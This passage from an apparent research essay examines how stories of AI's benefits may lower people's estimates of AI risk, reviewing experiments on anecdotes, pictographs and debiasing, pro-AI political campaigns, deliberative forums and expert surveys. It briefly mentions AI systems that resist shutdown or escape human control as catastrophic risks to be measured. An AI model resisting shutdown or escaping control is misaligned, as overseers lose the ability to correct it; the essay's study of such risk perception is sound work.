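An anecdote might have less influence if the overall success rate were easier to understand. Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005) tested this in *Reducing the influence of anecdotal reasoning on people's health care decisions* with prospective jurors in Philadelphia and travellers at Detroit's airport. Participants imagined having angina, a chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart, and chose between bypass surgery and balloon angioplasty, which is less invasive. They learned how often each treatment works and read accounts by invented patients. The share of these patients whose treatment worked matched the cure rates for some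 participants but not for others.

When the cure rates appeared in ordinary prose, 41% of participants chose bypass surgery after reading representative anecdotes and 20% after reading unrepresentative ones. Other participants took a quiz about the rates and saw them in a pictograph, which uses rows of symbols to show the share of patients who recover. In that group, 38% chose bypass after representative anecdotes and 44% after unrepresentative ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

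A second study suggests that the pictograph was responsible for the improvement. The quiz made no difference, with 27% choosing bypass after taking it and 28% without it. The pictograph raised the share from 27% to 40%. (Fagerlin and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for this, but their test statistic implies one of about 0.01.)

Later results are less encouraging. Line, Jaramillo and colleagues (2024), in *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information*, told people about an invented trial in which vitamin B-12 injections worked for 87.3% of patients with chronic headaches. Some also read about Jamie, a patient in the trial who had no side effects but whose headaches continued. The trial's failure rate already included Jamie's case, so it added no information. But people who read about Jamie thought the injections were less effective and were less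 willing to try them or give them to a child.

In the largest of these headache experiments, with 1,539 people, half the participants saw a pictograph of 100 patients. If they also read about Jamie, a circle around one of the figures showed that Jamie was part of the trial. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the pictograph raised belief in the treatment by 1.02 and Jamie's story lowered it by 1.49. The pictograph therefore offset about two-thirds of the story's effect, but the story lowered belief just as much among people who saw the pictograph as among those who didn't.

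This kind of correction works only if the picture and the anecdote have opposite effects on how people judge the treatment. A pictograph of a high success rate wouldn't offset a story about a success, because both would make the treatment look better.

Success stories had less influence in these experiments. When Jamie's headaches improved, the story had no detectable effect beyond that of the success rate, probably because people who know that a treatment works 87% of the time already expect to hear of successes. Stories of AI's benefits often come without a success rate, so this result is only mildly reassuring about them. When Line and colleagues gave people one success story and one failure story, the success did not reliably cancel the effect of the failure. In a further experiment, stories of failures and bad experiences still had an effect when people received real leaflets about HPV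 tests, epidurals and hormonal contraceptive devices.

*The Role of Information Visualisation and Anecdotal Evidence* surveyed medical students about a pill that reduces the risk of heart disease. A pictograph seemed to weaken the influence of anecdotes on how effective the students thought the pill was, but not on whether they would prescribe it. Tables may be less useful than pictures. According to *Do personal stories make patient decision aids more effective?*, a research review, a summary table failed to counter the influence of stories in a 2011 study of kidney dialysis.

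All these studies tried to correct judgments about the treatment described in the anecdote. For AI, a pictograph could show how often a program's suggestions lead to a useful drug, which should correct exaggerated ideas about drug discovery. It is unknown whether it would also correct an estimate of AI's other risks that a story had lowered. A similar pictograph for catastrophic AI risk itself isn't possible, because there is no record of past cases to base it on.

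### Telling people about the bias

Another approach is to explain the bias to people before they read the story. The best-known test of this comes from research on charity, where the explanation had an unwelcome side effect. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each for a short survey, then invited them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and others read statistics about millions of hungry people. Half of each group first read that people usually react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics.

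| Average donation | Read about Rokia | Read statistics |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson about the bias | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Lesson about the bias | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people more consistent, but only because those who read about Rokia gave half as much. Average giving across both groups fell from $2.00 to $1.31.

Small and colleagues worried that participants had taken "more strongly" to mean "too strongly" and donated less in order to please the researchers. So they ran a second study with 99 people, half of whom read instead that people react less strongly to statistics. The wording made no clear difference, and average donations in all four groups were between $1.00 and $1.43. But the groups were so small that the study could have missed a moderate difference.

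Other ways of encouraging analytical thought had a similar effect. People who read about Rokia alone gave $2.38, but those who also saw the statistics gave $1.43. In another study, people who had just done arithmetic gave Rokia $1.19, while those who had described their feelings about words such as "baby" gave $2.34. No group skipped both exercises, so the study alone can't show which one affected giving. But people gave $2.83 and $2.38 in the other studies, which suggests that arithmetic reduced giving more than thinking about feelings increased it. *Thinking, good and bad?* (2022) similarly reports that deliberation made people less willing to help overall.

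A lesson about the affect heuristic could have a comparable side effect. It might make people discount the cure in a story, and so underrate AI's benefits, without improving their judgments of its risks. It might also change their answers but not their feelings. In the first charity study, the lesson had no significant effect on how upset, touched or sympathetic people said they were. If good feelings about AI also persist after a warning, they could still influence later judgments, when people no longer have the warning in mind.

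However, the charity results are an unreliable basis for predictions. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry on *Sympathy and callousness*, lists a failed 2024 replication of the identified-victim effect by Maier and colleagues. If that effect isn't real, there is nothing for a lesson about it to correct.

As Small and colleagues point out, there is no correct amount to give to charity, so the charity studies could show only that people were inconsistent. A test on AI would have a baseline, because a story with no bearing on the chance of extinction should not change people's estimates of that chance. Researchers could then see whether a warning returns the estimates to their original level, has no effect or makes people overcorrect.

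### Considering the opposite

Warning people that they may be making a mistake doesn't show them how to avoid it, but asking them to consider the opposite gives them something specific to do. In a 1984 experiment, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students research for and against the idea that the death penalty deters murder. People tend to find fault with research that contradicts their views. Having the students ask whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite result helped more than telling them to be fair and unbiased.

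A reader of the Castleman's story could do something similar by imagining that the program had suggested a useless drug and the patient had died, then asking whether that would have made it more likely that a future AI system will escape human control. If not, the reader should also accept that the patient's recovery doesn't make it less likely. But some readers may think the failure would have mattered, perhaps because they see unreliable programs as a sign of careless developers. They have a reason to take some comfort from the success, and can then ask how much.

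A cruder approach would be to ask people to list reasons AI might be dangerous after they read about a benefit. This could easily overcorrect. When Efendić asked people to think of eight deaths from a cause instead of two, they gave higher estimates of its death toll. A long list of dangers might likewise raise perceived risk even if the dangers are implausible.

### Giving both sides together

In their British study, Efendic and colleagues gave an extra group of 192 people information about both the benefits and the risks of a technology. They excluded this group from their analysis because a change in people's risk ratings no longer counts as a spillover from the benefits once they have read about the risks.

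The group that read both kinds of text could still help show whether reading about AI's benefits lowers perceived risk even when people also read about its risks. If this group rated the risks lower than people who read the same risk text alone, then giving both sides would not have removed the effect.

Messages that present both sides have had varied effects in AI experiments. In Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, the praise and the warning roughly cancelled out, so support for AI was about the same as among people who read neither. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the balanced speech raised the demand for political intervention by four points. A message that gives both sides equal space can therefore change opinion, and it may be misleading if the evidence for one side is much stronger.

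Unlike those experiments, *From Skynet to Siri* (Obozintsev, 2018), a master's thesis at the University of Delaware, reports a small experiment that measured how risky students thought AI was in general. It used four versions of a *New York Times* article about software that recognises emotions. One described benefits, such as better medical treatment and meal plans. Another described dangers, such as insurers charging more when a customer seems depressed. A third included both, and the last included neither. The 176 students then said how safe they thought AI was and how worried they were that it could threaten the existence of the human race.

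None of the versions had a detectable effect on either answer. The only significant result was that students who read about both benefits and dangers felt more hopeful and enthusiastic than those who read about only one. Obozintsev suggests that many students already associated AI with killer robots, so an article that acknowledged dangers seemed more credible when it turned to the benefits. If so, presenting both sides could strengthen the warm feelings that good news creates, which is the opposite of what a remedy should do.

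But the result may well be due to chance. The thesis tested about a dozen outcomes in three ways each, and one or two of that many tests will usually reach significance even if nothing has an effect. With only about 44 students per version, the experiment would also miss any difference between two versions smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations, which is several times the size of most effects of messages about AI. And it didn't check whether students had read the article. Few experiments have had people read only about AI's benefits and then rate its safety separately, but this one was far too small to show whether the benefits made AI seem safer.

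### Asking better questions

Some of the apparent effect of good news on risk judgments may come from how the questions are asked. People who are asked only one question about a technology may use it to give their overall opinion of it, so researchers should ask about benefits separately. This does not eliminate the effect, however. Efendic and colleagues asked about risk and benefit separately, in random order, and texts describing high benefits still lowered risk ratings by about half a point.

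Asking different people about risks and benefits doesn't seem to remove the correlation either. In Skagerlund and colleagues' online study of 575 Swedish adults, one group rated only the risks of 64 activities, another rated only the benefits, and a third rated both. The correlation between average risk and average benefit was −0.86 for the separate groups and −0.85 for the group that rated both. This shows that the pattern isn't just caused by people trying to make their two answers consistent. It is weaker evidence on whether feelings distort the ratings, since activities such as smoking and reading really do differ in both risk and benefit.

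A more promising step is to ask separately how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of medical leaflets, describes a study of vaccination in which patients' stories made side effects seem less likely but more severe. A single question about risk could have missed both changes, because they might have cancelled each other out. Studies are also hard to compare because they measure different things. *The narrative bias revisited* notes that some researchers measure the effect of stories on probability estimates, others on perceived risk and others on actual decisions.

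For AI, a researcher could ask three questions after a benefit story:

- How likely is it that AI will cause the deaths of at least a million people in the next 20 years?
- How serious would the lasting damage to society be if that happened?
- How much will AI improve medical treatment in the next 20 years?

Someone who has just read about a cure can then give a higher answer to the third question without changing their answers to the other two. Someone who uses "risky" to mean "bad overall" also has less opportunity to apply that meaning, because the first question asks only for the chance of a specific event.

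The questions should appear in random order because answering one can influence the answer to another. A person who has just described coming improvements in medicine may feel more optimistic when asked about deaths. Random order doesn't prevent this, but it stops the influence from always running in the same direction, and researchers can measure it by comparing people who saw the questions in different orders.

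Better questions can make the measurement more accurate, but they can't correct a reader's judgment of the risk. If good feelings make people think a disaster is less likely, they will give a lower answer to the first question however clearly the researcher words it, and they will need one of the other remedies.

### A pupil and three trials

Suppose an education ministry is deciding whether to buy an AI tutor, and officials hear about Amina, a 12-year-old who was two years behind in maths. She practised fractions with the tutor every evening and passed her exam. Her story shows that a child can use the tutor and do well, but not whether she would have caught up without it or how many others would do the same.

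Suppose the ministry also has results from three randomised trials, which are imaginary too. In one, teachers led the sessions with the tutor, maths scores rose by 0.25 standard deviations, and the strongest pupils gained most. In another, pupils could use the tutor whenever they liked but rarely did, and learned little more than pupils without it. In the last, access to a tutor lowered university students' final grades by 0.35 standard deviations. Trials like these are better evidence than Amina's story because they compare many students who had a tutor with similar students who didn't.

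Standard deviations mean little to most officials, but the results are easy to convert into numbers that a pictograph could show. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.25 puts the average pupil with the tutor ahead of about 60 in every 100 pupils without it. A loss of 0.35 puts the average student ahead of only about 36 in 100. A briefing could then include both the story and the trials:

> Amina caught up in maths with the help of an AI tutor. In a trial where teachers led the sessions, the average pupil with a tutor did better than about 60 in 100 pupils without one. In a trial where pupils could choose when to use the tutor, they rarely used it, and it seemed to add little. In a university trial, the average student with access to a tutor did better than only about 36 in 100 students without it. These results are not evidence about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

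The briefing reports the three results separately because the trials involved different ages and ways of teaching, so an average would be misleading. A ministry would learn more by asking which trial its own plan resembles. The strongest pupils gained most from the teacher-led sessions, so a child who is two years behind, like Amina, may not be typical of those the tutor helps. The same figures would also help readers interpret a story of harm, such as one about a student who let the tutor do all the work and then failed the exam.

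The last sentence of the briefing is included because the trials could also influence judgments to which they are irrelevant. Officials who learn that the results are mixed may like AI a little less and so think a catastrophe more likely. If Amina's story had made a catastrophe seem less likely, this might return their estimate to where it started, but only because two irrelevant influences had cancelled out. The mixed results may not have this effect, since texts about the low benefits of nuclear power and other technologies did not raise perceived risk. If they do, the last sentence might not prevent it, because people in the experiment with invented companies were still slightly influenced by stories they knew to be irrelevant. To judge catastrophic risk, officials would need different evidence, such as tests of whether advanced AI systems resist being shut down.

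## Benefit stories in AI policy deliberation

Few officials get a briefing that presents one pupil's success with AI alongside the results of three trials. Officials usually hear benefit stories from people who want a particular decision, and the stories may have little bearing on that decision.

### What the campaigns ask for

An advertisement by the American Edge Project, a coalition that promotes technology's contribution to the American economy, combines a mild benefit story with a vague political request. In the script, which was online by July 2024, the co-owner of a growing drinks company explains that AI helps the business run more efficiently, then says that "our leaders should continue to protect America's competitive edge". That could mean subsidies, export controls or no new rules at all. The company's experience is some evidence that AI can help a small business, but it doesn't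 help anyone choose among those policies.

Much more money arrived in 2025. In August, Fortune (2025) reported the launch of Leading the Future, a $100 million network of super PACs (American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums). Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The network promised to oppose policies that "make it harder to bring AI's benefits into the world". By October, its nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, was preparing a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). The campaign's main request was for federal rather than state regulation of AI.

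Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) describes how, by May 2026, the two groups were telling voters about AI's economic benefits while looking for allies in the next Congress who would pass a national framework. Those benefits are only weak support for a national framework. A national law might protect them better than state laws would, but people can't work out which government should regulate AI just from hearing that it will make the country richer.

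The connection between benefit and policy is closer in the case of data centres. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported at the end of August that Build American AI, which had about $50 million, planned to spend millions in the fight over data centres, beginning in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. If a proposed data centre would bring jobs to a town, those jobs are a direct reason for the town to approve it, to be weighed against the electricity and water it would use.

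Some of this spending goes on advertisements that don't tell benefit stories. In online advertisements, Build American AI asked people to leave their contact details to help "beat China", according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement in which part of the Leading the Future network called a congressional candidate, Chris Gober, a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI. Neither appeal relies on good feelings about AI, so the success of these advertisements would not be evidence that benefit stories work.

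Election results are a poor measure of whether these messages work. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (July 2026) reported that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. Even a string of victories would be hard to interpret, because a super PAC can choose candidates who were likely to win anyway. To learn whether the advertisements changed perceived risk, a researcher would have to show them in randomly chosen places and survey people both there and elsewhere.

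There is a little evidence on which kinds of message reach Congress. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about five million Twitter messages about AI from the public with those from members of Congress between 2017 and the start of 2021. Attention in Congress tended to follow public attention, but only when the public was discussing AI's economic aspects. Stories about jobs and growth may therefore have a better chance of reaching the agenda than stories about fairness. Like the experiment with emails to state legislators, the study measured attention, not opinion.

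### The case for telling benefit stories

The best-known case for describing AI's benefits vividly is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who also warns about AI's dangers. Amodei argued that most people underestimate both how good AI could be and how bad its risks could be. He described a future in which AI does nearly everything biologists do, including designing and running experiments, and discoveries on the scale of gene editing come at least ten times as fast. He was deliberately detailed because he thinks a concrete picture advances discussion more than an abstract and heavily hedged one.

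The essay gives two reasons why the benefits deserve attention in politics. The first is that people who are asked to confront a danger need something to fight for, and Amodei writes that "we need hope as well" as fear. The second is that good technologies can arrive late or in a weaker form. He cites nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts as technologies held back by regulation or misplaced fears, and he thinks the bureaucracy around clinical trials adds needless delay. Nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a treatment had come sooner, so nobody can testify about their cases at hearings. A story about a patient who got the treatment in time is one way to represent them.

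Advocates of benefit stories can add that the public is already pessimistic. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans in the spring how they felt about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical" from a list that allowed several answers. If people overlook benefits because bad news influences them more, a vivid story about a benefit could bring their judgment closer to the truth.

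Most of these claims are empirical, and some are better supported than others. Some benefits are certainly real, since the man with Castleman's disease is in remission. It is less clear that people overlook them, since most Americans in the Annenberg survey already expected AI to help medical research. They could still be underestimating how much it will help, as Amodei believes, but his evidence is a forecast.

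A poll can show that people are pessimistic about AI, but showing that their pessimism is biased requires a separate estimate of the danger. Even if people are too worried, a story about a cure doesn't address that error. It is a good reply to someone who thinks AI has no medical use, but someone who overestimates the chance that AI will escape human control needs evidence about control. If the story does lower that person's estimate, it may easily lower it too far or not far enough.

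The argument about delay is the strongest of these, and a committee can put numbers on it. Suppose a rule would delay a diagnostic tool by six months, and the tool would save 1,000 lives a year. The delay would result in 500 deaths. If the same rule lowered the chance of an accident that kills a million people by 0.05 percentage points, it would save 500 lives on average, equal to the number lost to the delay. These figures are invented, and reasonable people will disagree about whether to treat a certain loss and a small chance of a huge one in the same way. But a committee can't make the comparison without knowing how long the delay is, how many people the tool would help and how much the rule would reduce the danger, and a patient's story contains none of this. The delay may be zero if the rule covers only the largest general-purpose models and the tool isn't one of them.

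### The case against

Amodei himself gives some of the reasons for restraint. He says Anthropic usually talks more about risks because market forces will bring most of the benefits anyway, whereas people's choices can greatly change the risks. If so, legislators' time is better spent on the risks. He also worries that AI companies that dwell on benefits can come across as propagandists or as trying to distract from the downsides. An advocate of faster development would reply that markets can't deliver a treatment that regulators have held up. So the two sides disagree partly about how much of the benefit depends on policy, which researchers could study rule by rule.

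Critics can also object that the stories are selected. A campaign can test the stories of several people whom AI has helped and use the one that audiences respond to best. Whether the objection applies is again partly an empirical question, because it would not apply to a hospital that reported every case in order.

The more important objection for policy is that a benefit from one use of AI is weak evidence about the danger of another. Advocates seldom claim otherwise, and Amodei says that the risks are serious, so the objection matters only if audiences make that inference themselves. Experiments on other technologies suggest that they do, but the evidence for AI is still indirect. This is a good reason not to treat patients' stories as evidence about other uses, though it would be unreasonable to keep patients out of hearings because of it.

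### What happens when people hear both sides

Deliberative polls give people much more time and more balanced information than a campaign advertisement, which lasts seconds and gives one side. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced materials, let them talk in small groups and question competing experts, then survey them again. Citizens' panels and assemblies are usually smaller and longer, and end with participants writing recommendations. If good feelings about AI's benefits make people careless about its risks, these events should show whether this effect persists after serious discussion.

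Norway held one of the few public deliberations on AI policy with a proper comparison group. For *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues recruited 207 people in 2022 from a random draw of about 24,000. According to Arnesen's *Enhancing public sector AI*, participants read briefing materials beforehand and spent five hours on the day in online discussions and question sessions. One group of 118 discussed whether the government should use AI to help settle refugees, decide on parole and choose which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work. The comparison group of 89 discussed carbon capture and storage.

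Support for using AI rose by 0.85 to 1.0 points more in the AI group on a seven-point scale, or roughly 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations. This is several times the effect of a typical short message about AI. Support rose by about the same amount for all three uses, although people were much warier of AI in parole decisions both before and after. Participants could have come to feel better about government AI in general, or they could have learned something relevant to all three uses, such as how officials make these decisions now. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it asked about knowledge and support but not about risk. Participants were also better educated than those who did not take part (61% had been to university or college, compared with 36%).

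The most useful event for examining views of benefits and risks separately is a forum that Meta held with Stanford University in October 2023. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report on 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States who spent a weekend discussing how AI chatbots should behave. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials, which gave arguments for and against each proposal. Before and after the discussions, participants said whether they agreed with eight statements about chatbots, three about benefits and five about risks.

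| Change in share who agreed, in percentage points | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit: save companies time and resources | +0.3 | +5.4 | +9.8 | +4.4 |
| Benefit: help people become more creative | +4.9 | +9.1 | +6.8 | +4.7 |
| Benefit: will make people feel less lonely | +0.1 | +7.6 | +10.6 | +5.7 |
| Risk: replicate biases in their training data | +2.9 | +3.9 | +11.3 | +11.7 |
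| Risk: raise concerns about privacy and data security | +1.9 | +9.7 | +7.4 | +2.3 |
| Risk: may misread questions or answer incorrectly | −1.7 | +4.3 | +3.2 | −0.2 |
| Risk: increase the spread of fake news | −8.4 | +0.9 | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| Risk: will cost students the ability to think critically | −7.1 | −1.9 | −4.4 | −0.7 |

Agreement with the benefit statements rose in every country, by 5.8 points on average. Agreement with the risk statements rose in 12 of the 20 cases, and by 1.7 points on average. It should have fallen if participants had simply come to like chatbots more and judged everything by that feeling. People became more worried about bias and privacy and less worried about students, which looks more like learning about particular problems than a change in one overall feeling.

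The table can't rule out the affect heuristic. The people who came to see the most benefit may also have come to see less risk, and averages would hide this. Agreement with both kinds of statement could also have risen because fewer people were undecided, as happened with many of the policy proposals. Some of the change may be unrelated to the discussions, since the share who had ever used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between the two surveys. None of the statements was about catastrophic AI risk.

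The evidence is clearer that the event changed participants' views on rules, because Chang and colleagues compared them with 1,108 people who answered both surveys without taking part. One proposal would have let chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them. American opposition rose from 36% to 52%, and support fell relative to the comparison group in all four countries, clearly so in three. Participants evidently came to want stricter limits on AI even as the share who thought it had a positive impact rose by four to nine points in each country.

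In 2024, a Belgian panel of 60 people met for three weekends, beginning with demonstrations of AI in 15 areas such as health, defence and the media. By the end, according to the report published by Missions Publiques, their average trust in AI had risen from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5. Worry about its development had fallen from 3.5 to 2.8, and agreement that it threatens employment had fallen from 2.9 to 1.5.

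This is the pattern the affect heuristic predicts, and demonstrations are probably the nearest thing in these events to a benefit story. But agreement that AI has many useful applications was already 4.9 at the start, so discovering that AI was useful is unlikely to be why people became less worried. They may have warmed to it after seeing it work. They also heard a presentation on the European Union's AI Act, and it is reasonable to worry less after learning that there are rules. Without a comparison group, we can't tell these explanations apart, and the report warns against generalising from its figures.

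Other panels recorded what their members concluded, but not whether their views had changed. In November 2025, 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland deliberated for four days. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), they all recognised AI's "immense potential to improve society", and they also proposed a federal AI office and limits on what AI systems can decide for themselves. This combination of views was already common in a survey of 734 people before the assembly, in which 56% thought AI would greatly improve health care and 70% wanted the authorities to regulate its development strictly. Zhang's *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (2024) describes an American assembly whose 40 members likewise weighed the benefits and harms of each use. For example, they saw that face recognition could help with public safety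 but worried that it would invade privacy and discriminate.

Many people also accept the argument about lost benefits and still want regulation. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 1,202 adults, who first read that AI might create life-saving drugs and detect tumours earlier than doctors can, and then read about its dangers. They then judged five arguments for and five against making AI programs pass tests before companies or agencies use them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan. 60% were convinced by the opposing argument that too much caution could deprive people of many of AI's possible benefits, but 79% favoured the tests, so at least 39% must have done both.

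The survey recorded people's views only after they had read the arguments, so it can't show whether reading about the benefits reduced support for the tests. Both sides also had the same number of arguments, but those for the tests were more vivid. Supporters could point to people who were wrongly accused of fraud because of a faulty program, some of whom lost their homes. Opponents had no comparable story. One about a patient whose treatment the tests would have delayed might have made their case more persuasive.

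Views of benefit and risk did not always move in opposite directions at these events. They did in Belgium, but participants in the Meta forum came to see more benefit and also more of some risks. Where participants considered rules, they often wanted both the benefits and the rules.

### Rules for hearings and briefings

Legislators can't spend a weekend on every bill, but a committee can borrow parts of the method. Researchers have tested only the full combination of balanced materials, small groups and expert questioning, and they measured opinions rather than accuracy. The four rules below are inferred from the research, and nobody seems to have tried them in a real hearing.

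A committee can first ask what a story is evidence of. The chair could ask the witness how the organisation chose the case, how many similar attempts failed and what would probably have happened without AI. The chair could then ask which claim about the bill the answers support. This should stop the committee from treating one cure as evidence of how often AI succeeds, though a story can still slightly influence people who know it is irrelevant.

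Members should also consider how the rule under debate would affect each benefit. If a hospital's program finds drugs for rare diseases, it matters whether the bill would apply to the program and, if so, how long it would delay it. Sometimes a small change to the bill will protect the benefit. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial matters, but became more open to it if the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it. A rule can also require the benefit. DDI's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a call for a law that would let companies use data from Scotland's health service only if the public benefited.

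It is practical to organise a discussion by matching AI's benefits to specific rules. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberative poll that took its proposals from a Colorado law on AI systems that make decisions about people in areas such as work and housing. It is not known whether matching benefits to rules reduces the effect of benefit stories on judgments of unrelated risks.

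A third rule is to have members privately write down, before and after testimony, their estimates of the chance of two or three specific harms, such as an AI system causing at least a million deaths within 20 years. Anyone whose estimate changed would try to name the evidence that changed it. A member whose estimate of that harm halved after a morning of testimony about cancer screening would have a reason to reconsider the new estimate.

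In the original experiment on nuclear power and in its replication, everyone rated the risks before reading about the benefits, and their ratings still fell afterward. Recording an estimate first therefore makes the change visible but doesn't prevent it. Researchers haven't tested whether people correct themselves when they see the change and have to explain it.

The estimates would be more useful to each member than to anyone studying the committee. With 20 members whose changes typically differ by about ten percentage points, the average change has to exceed four or five points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The estimates should also be anonymous, since a legislator who expects their number to be published will choose a politically safe one. Some members might stick to their first figure to seem consistent, which would hide the influence of both good and bad evidence.

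The last rule is to treat stories of harm the same way. The cases of people wrongly accused of fraud are strong evidence that governments should test such programs before using them, but a chair should still ask those people's representatives the same questions about selection and relevance. This matters for accuracy as well as fairness, because bad news tends to have the larger spillover, and a committee that questioned only the hopeful stories would leave the stronger influence unchecked.

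## Surveys of expert opinion on AI risk

Committees that want better evidence than a patient's story often ask what AI researchers think. But if researchers judge AI's risks partly by how much they like AI, surveying more of them won't correct that bias, because averaging reduces random errors but not an error that most of them share.

Expertise might protect AI researchers from this effect. In the research Yudkowsky cited, financial analysts let their liking for a stock affect their view of its risk only when they didn't know the stock well. AI researchers know current systems well, but none of them has seen an AI catastrophe, so they may judge that risk much as an analyst judges an unfamiliar stock.

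### Toxicologists and biotechnology experts

In *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996) surveyed the British Toxicology Society, and 312 of its 857 members replied. The toxicologists thought most of the 29 listed hazards were fairly low in risk, with smoking and asbestos the main exceptions. Ninety-three percent agreed that chemicals had improved people's health more than they had harmed it.

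The 2007 review by Slovic, Finucane and colleagues describes further work with British toxicologists, whose ratings of risk and benefit were inversely related, like the public's. In a second study, 97 of them quickly rated how good or bad 30 substances seemed, including benzene and aspirin. They then judged the risk of exposure to each at less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. Of the 97, 95 saw more risk in the substances they felt worse about, though one might expect toxicologists to rate every substance as almost harmless at such doses. The median correlation between good feeling and risk was −0.50.

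This is good evidence that experts' feelings and risk judgments are correlated, but weaker evidence that the feelings cause the judgments. In the survey of the whole society, 32% agreed that there is a safe threshold dose for carcinogens that damage genes, compared with 76% for other carcinogens. A toxicologist who thinks no dose of benzene is completely safe has reason to rate a trace of it as riskier than a trace of aspirin, and may dislike benzene for the same reason.

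The toxicologists also responded to evidence of harm in a way that could reflect a liking for chemicals. About half agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. But when told of evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals, only 35% agreed that it would cause cancer in people. In an earlier American survey, the public had trusted animal studies more when the studies found cancer. The toxicologists had a scientific reason for their doubts, though. Most (86%) thought that animal studies overestimate the cancer risk to people because some effects occur only at high doses.

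*Expert and public perception of risk from biotechnology* (Savadori and Rumiati, 2004) compared experts with laypeople. The experts saw less harm and more usefulness in both food and medical applications. For food, perceived benefit helped to predict both groups' risk estimates. For medicine, it helped to predict the experts' estimates but not the public's, which depended only on potential harm. So the experts did not judge risk independently of benefit, and for medical applications their risk judgments seem to have been more closely tied to benefit than the public's were. They may have been relying on a good feeling about medical biotechnology, or on knowledge of how particular treatments work.

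### AI experts and the public

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, similar questions about AI. Each person rated 15 statements about what AI will do in the next ten years, drawn at random from a list of 71 that ranged from "improves our health" to "destroys humanity". They rated how likely each outcome was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and how positive or negative overall. The first three rows below use a scale from −100 to 100.

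| | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average perceived risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Average perceived benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Average overall evaluation | −4.0 | −19.7 |
| Correlation of risk and benefit across scenarios | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Correlation of risk and benefit across people | −0.30 | −0.64 |
| Weight of benefit relative to risk, across scenarios | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Weight of benefit relative to risk, across people | 3.2 | 1.9 |

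To calculate the correlation across scenarios, the researchers averaged the ratings of each scenario and compared the 71 averages. The correlation was almost the same for experts and the public, but careful judgment would also produce an inverse relationship between risk and usefulness here. For example, the experts rated misuse by criminals as very risky and not at all useful (78 and −62), and AI that helps with their own tasks as safe and useful (−35 and 76), and both ratings seem sensible.

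The choice of scenarios may also have produced some of the correlation, as Brauner and colleagues acknowledge. They took their list from expert workshops and earlier research, and people at a workshop are unlikely to propose a future in which AI does something that carries little risk and brings little benefit. The experts rated only two of the 71 scenarios below the midpoint on both risk and benefit: AI that determines people's leisure activities and AI that is humorous. Having few such scenarios lowers the correlation, whereas the bans that Finucane and colleagues describe would raise it.

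The experts rated 29 scenarios above the midpoint on both risk and benefit, more than in any other combination of high and low. For example, they rated AI that can optimise itself at 30 for risk and 58 for benefit. Experts who judged each scenario by a single good or bad feeling would be unlikely to give ratings like these.

The correlation across people compares each person's average risk rating with their average benefit rating. As in the time-pressure experiment, this is the better test of the affect heuristic. Perceived benefit accounted for about 41% of the variation in perceived risk among the public, but only 9% among the experts. The choice of scenarios affects this correlation much less, but still a little, because a person who happened to get several grim scenarios would give higher risk ratings and lower benefit ratings than someone who got cheerful ones.

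The difference between the groups is too large to be chance. Experts may rely less on an overall feeling about AI, or their feelings about AI may vary less, since a correlation is usually weaker when people are more alike. Neither correlation shows that feeling is the cause, because a person who thinks AI works reliably will also expect more benefit and less danger from it. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, writes that both groups exhibited the affect heuristic, but the survey found only the inverse relationship that the heuristic would predict. Brauner and colleagues themselves suggest another explanation, that people want their opinions to be consistent.

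Their best-known result is that experts give risk only a third of the weight they give benefit, while the public gives it half. This comes from a regression that predicts each person's overall evaluation of AI. Among experts, a one-point increase in perceived benefit was associated with an evaluation 0.62 points higher, and a one-point increase in perceived risk with an evaluation 0.20 points lower. For the public, the figures were 0.70 and 0.36. Because the sample included so few experts, their true ratio of benefit weight to risk weight could be anywhere from about two to seven. The difference between experts and the public also nearly disappears in the comparison across scenarios.

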